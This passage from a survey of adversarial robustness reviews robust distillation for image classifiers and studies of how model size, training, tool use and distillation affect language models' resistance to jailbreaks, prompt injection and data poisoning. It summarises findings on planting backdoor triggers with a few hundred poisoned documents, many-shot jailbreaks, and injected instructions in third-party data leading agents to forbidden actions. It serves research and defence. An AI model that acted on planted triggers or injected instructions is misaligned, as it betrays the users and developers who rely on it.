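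Three papers from 2026 extend the approach. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* uses two teachers, one for clean images and one for adversarial ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* applies distillation to certified robustness, which is mathematically guaranteed. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* trains the student on two altered versions of each image, one that misleads the student and one chosen to suit the teacher. It reports the highest AutoAttack accuracy among the student methods tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

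Distillation isn't the only way to make a small network robust. Lee and Chung's list of public teachers includes a network of ResNet-18's size, trained using generated images, with 87.35% clean accuracy and 58.50% AutoAttack accuracy, over four points better than AdaAD's best ResNet-18. This network had more training data, and distillation might also work better with generated images, but the result shows that the distilled students had not reached the limit for their size.

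These papers report no adaptive attack that has broken robust distillation, but they also describe no serious attempt to design one. The finished student is an ordinary network with no added randomness or image processing, so an attacker has less to adapt to than with many other defences, and a white-box attack such as AutoAttack already tests the whole defence.

The usual signs of gradient masking are also missing. Zi and colleagues' RSLAD-trained ResNet-18 classified 64.11% of images correctly under PGD examples transferred from another network and 57.90% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, compared with 51.49% under the full AutoAttack. Lee and Chung (2025) retrained ResNet-18 with a suitable teacher and measured AutoAttack accuracies of 48.78% for ARD, 50.58% for RSLAD and 52.43% for AdaAD, close to the earlier results. The advantage over TRADES is often only two or three points,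 and a stronger attack could still remove some of it.

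## 2023–2026: size, distillation and attacks on language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An adversarial input is text written or altered to make the model do something its developer tried to prevent. The two most common forms are jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for someone else.

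Researchers can't set a small limit ε on changes to text as they do for images. The limit is meant to ensure that an altered image still shows the same thing. In text, adding "not" can reverse the meaning, while adding a page of irrelevant words may leave it intact. Someone writing a jailbreak also has no reason to make it inconspicuous. Tests of language models therefore limit the length of the added text, the number of attempts or the amount of computation, and report the share of attacks that succeed.

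### Size without adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* tested ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same text, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam or judging whether a film review is positive. Each attack added a short string of tokens that left the correct answer unchanged. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a small model's ordinary mistakes weren't counted as successful attacks.

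Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, a gradient-guided attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost 100% of the time and the largest less than 20%. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when the task was to say which of two words was longer. The Qwen2.5 results were similarly mixed.

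Size helped more consistently in a separate test of whether Qwen2.5 chat models would answer harmful questions, where the attack was less successful with every increase in size. These models had already been through safety training, and the researchers suggest that larger models learn more from each safety example.

### Adversarial training and the cost of attack

The same researchers then put the classifiers through repeated rounds of adversarial training. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher. Larger models were also more robust when the researchers moved the attack string from the end of the text to slightly earlier, but no model was reliably robust when they moved it to the beginning.

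The researchers measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, and how this grows with the computation used for adversarial training. At every model size, the computation needed for the attack grew more slowly than the computation used for defence. If it grew as the square root, for example, a defender who used four times as much computation would force the attacker to use only twice as much. But the defender's disadvantage shrank as models got larger. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it, although none of the models tested had reached that point.

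*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the Pythia data and found that the computation needed for adversarial training to bring attack success below 10% grows as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation for adversarial training. Its original training needs ten times as much, because all the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so defence takes a smaller share of the total as models grow. The exponent is quite uncertain (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), and the result covers only classifiers and one kind of attack.

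### Comparisons within model families in 2026

Newer studies compare sizes within a family of chat models, but they disagree about the direction of the effect. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested published jailbreaks on twelve models. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation different attacks need. *SSP-Bench* (2026) counted unsafe answers to a broad set of prompts, and *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested prompt injections. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded or of answers that were unsafe, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B):

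| Test | Family | Results, from smaller to larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Pal, jailbreaks | Qwen2.5 | 70.8% (0.5B), 51.2% (7B), 12.6% (72B) |
| Pal, jailbreaks | Llama 3 | 65.6% (1B), 53.8% (3B), 17.4% (70B) |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues, gradient attack | Qwen2.5 | 99% (0.5B), 81% (3B), 73% (7B) |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues, ready-made templates | Qwen2.5 | 99% (0.5B), 98% (3B), 94% (7B) |
| *SSP-Bench*, unsafe answers | Gemma 3 | 6.2% (1B), 8.6% (4B), 15.6% (12B), 14.5% (27B) |
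| *Readable Before Actionable*, prompt injections | Qwen2.5 | 32.1% (0.5B), 37.5% (1.5B), 47.0% (7B), 42.5% (14B) |

Pal's results show the largest benefit from size, but part of it may come from how the models ran. The small models ran locally in a compressed 4-bit form, while the largest ran on commercial servers with different settings. The Llama models also came from two different releases. The automatic judge of attack success agreed less with a human checker on the models that failed most often. Excluding all incoherent replies narrowed the gap between small and large models but didn't close it.

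Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the gradient attack needs 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the 7B model as on the 0.5B model. Most of that increase comes from running a bigger network, because the attack runs the target many times per step and the 7B model has 14 times as many parameters. The ready-made templates, which require far fewer runs, needed only 2.8 times as much computation on the larger model.

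Some small models look safe because they can't do what the attacker wants. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), attacks succeeded only 0.1% of the time against an agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) built on the 0.6B Qwen3 model, but the agent also completed only 10.2% of its ordinary tasks. Limited ability doesn't explain every case in which a larger model did worse. The 1.5B and 7B models in the prompt-injection test both handled over 90% of clean tasks, and the 7B model was still easier to attack. In an example from SSP-Bench, the 1B Gemma model refused a harmful request, while the 27B model gave a disclaimer and then complied.

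Training often matters more than size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested an 8B model at four successive points in its training. The ready-made templates succeeded 100% of the time before any safety training, 50% after the first stage and 90% after the last, a much wider range than the five-point difference between the 0.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models. Comparing models from different developers, Pal found that jailbreaks succeeded 25.4% of the time against the 3.8B Phi-3.5-mini and 41.0% of the time against the 47B Mixtral. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which covers seven models of 3B to 14B from five developers, also found that size did not predict robustness.

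Similar disagreements appear in narrower tests. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. It argues that larger models tolerate more tampering with those examples, but calls raw parameter count a noisy predictor. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score other models' answers, at 1B, 3B and 8B parameters. The 3B model was generally the most robust, and one type of attack became more successful with every increase in size.

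### Stronger targets and stronger attackers

An attacker can use a large model too. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings. They measured each model's general ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. More capable models were harder to jailbreak and better at jailbreaking others. Success depended mainly on the capability gap between attacker and target, and fell rapidly once the target was more capable.

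A larger model may therefore be safer against today's attackers but lose that advantage when stronger attacking models appear. Four early Llama models were the main exceptions, resisting attacks much better than their ability would predict. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training.

Attacks by people show a weaker link with capability. In 2025, almost 2,000 participants in a public competition tried about 1.8 million times to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports only a limited correlation between robustness and either size or capability among the 22 models tested. For instance, it describes GPT-4.5 as about ten times as large as GPT-4o, but their robustness differed by much less.

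The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used data from this competition and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that the effort a company puts into its defences matters most. When it tested two leading systems released six months apart, experts needed 10 minutes to find a general jailbreak for one and more than seven hours for the other.

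A later competition tested 13 models with prompt injections that also had to stay hidden from the user. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The correlation between success rate and capability was again weak (r = −0.31) and could be due to chance. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, however, the rate fell steadily from 1.3% for Haiku, the least capable model, to 0.5% for Opus, the most capable.

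### Long contexts, images and tools

Large commercial models often read images, use software tools and accept longer prompts than small models do. Unlike extra parameters, these features enlarge the attack surface in the security sense. A developer could add them to a small model or leave them out of a large one.

A long prompt can hold many examples of bad behaviour, which a model may then imitate. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) identifies prompt length as the main influence, ahead of the details of the attack. Model size also seems to contribute, since Canale's review of earlier work reports that larger models needed fewer examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes the problem as common to language models that are large enough and accept long enough prompts. The likely reason is in-context learning, which makes a model more useful but also lets it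 learn from an attacker's examples. This is the clearest case of an ability that grows with model size helping the attacker.

Tools that let a model read third-party data give attackers another way to reach it. In the 2025 competition, 5.7% of attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded, compared with 27.1% of those placed in third-party data. The gap was widest for attacks meant to make the agent take a forbidden action, which succeeded 4.2% of the time in the chat and 36.8% of the time in third-party data. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so these figures don't isolate the effect of where the attack was placed.

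Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time on agents that used tools through text, 3.13% on agents that operated a computer from screenshots, and 2.51% on coding agents. But some models were weakest in the screenshot tasks. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in those tasks, compared with 8.9% in the text-based tool tasks. Three of the 13 models couldn't process images, so attackers couldn't reach them through screenshots.

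### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with a model's training text. This is called data poisoning, and it can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. One might expect larger models to be better protected, because they normally train on more text, so a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of it.

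Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a model was nearly the same across model sizes. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

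The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned an existing 8B model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because the attack surface expands with the training data while the attacker's task stays nearly the same. The term "attack surface" is accurate here, since every additional web page in the training data is another place where an attacker could act. But the extra exposure comes from the data, so a small model trained on the same collection would share it. Extra parameters may also contribute. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work that found larger models more susceptible to poisoning, and suggest that these models' faster learning from few examples may offset the dilution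 of poisoned text by clean text.

The experiments tested simple backdoors and didn't check whether backdoors planted during the original training would survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. Canale planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5B to 72B. Training against the known trigger removed it within 256 examples, but safety training that didn't use the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes.

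### Whether distilled language models stay safe

Distilling a language model often means fine-tuning a smaller model (the student) on text generated by a larger one (the teacher), without using the teacher's probabilities. The student has usually had its own safety training, so distillation can weaken the effects of that training as well as fail to pass on the teacher's resistance to attacks.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tried to pass on that resistance directly, using OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. Only 3.1% of the jailbreaks tested worked on o1-mini, but training on its refusals made the students easier to jailbreak. The paper suggests that distillation amplified the teacher's few weaknesses and erased some of the students' earlier safety training. It also notes that fine-tuning even on harmless data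 can weaken a model's safety, so the teacher may not be the cause.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports the simpler explanation. Across several model families, distillation on harmless tasks made student models better at those tasks but more likely to comply with harmful requests. The experiments updated only a small set of added parameters, so the size of the effect could differ when the whole model is retrained.

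Distilled models also show no consistent link between size and safety. Pal cites a study of models distilled from DeepSeek in which a gradient attack succeeded about 33% of the time on the 1.5B student and 55% on the 32B one. Pal's own tests showed the opposite trend. The cited study gives some support to the idea that a smaller student is safer, but it compares students with one another and not with their teacher.

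Students can also pick up unwanted traits. In *Imprinting* (2026), teachers that had become more accepting of harm passed this disposition on through data that contained no harmful requests or refusals. Such transfer is easy to miss because evaluations of distilled models usually check whether the student kept the teacher's skills, not its safety, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out.

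Narrower behaviours are less readily transferred. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers with a backdoor that made them refuse whenever a trigger appeared. Students trained on the teacher's sampled text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained to match its logits could inherit much more. Logits also show how likely the teacher was to produce other tokens, which sampled text mostly leaves out. The paper warns against relying on distillation to filter out a teacher's hidden behaviour.

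Distillation can preserve or improve safety when the training targets it. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused almost everything, including harmless requests. The students learned safer behaviour without becoming reluctant to answer 805 harmless test questions. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the model as its own teacher. The teacher refuses a harmful request, and the student learns to give the same response when an attack disguises that request. The student is the same size as its teacher, so any improvement comes from training on attacks. Adversarially robust distillation pairs clean and altered images in the same way.

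### Distillation after unlearning

Developers sometimes use unlearning, a further round of training meant to remove a dangerous capability. This usually suppresses the capability without erasing it, and an attacker with the model's parameters can often restore it with a little fine-tuning. Distilling the model into a fresh network offers some protection against this retraining.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, then tried to remove its knowledge of Korean. They trained an ideal teacher that had never seen Korean, then taught two students to copy its outputs, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random parameters. Both students behaved almost exactly like the teacher. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual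 model relearned it quickly, while the other relearned it about as slowly as the teacher.

The two students had the same architecture, so size can't explain the difference. The first still had traces of Korean in its parameters that its outputs no longer showed, while the second had learned only from the teacher's outputs. Students distilled from a model that had been through ordinary unlearning, instead of from the ideal teacher, also relearned more slowly, both for Korean and for multiplication and division.

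Training a student from random parameters is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where θ stands for the parameters, N is random noise and β sets its strength. A higher α erases more of the old network and takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of a model retrained without the unwanted data, using 60–80% of the computation.

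The results were less clear when the researchers tried to remove knowledge relevant to weapons from Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with 2 billion parameters. The method slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled the model on too little text, only 0.015% as much as its original training data.

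Defensive distillation also trained a second network to copy a first of the same size, but it was meant to resist altered inputs. Lee and colleagues instead considered an attacker who changes the model's parameters, and they measured only how quickly fine-tuning restored a capability. A jailbreak can't draw out knowledge that a model has really lost, but their experiments don't show that the student is any better at resisting misleading prompts about what it still knows.
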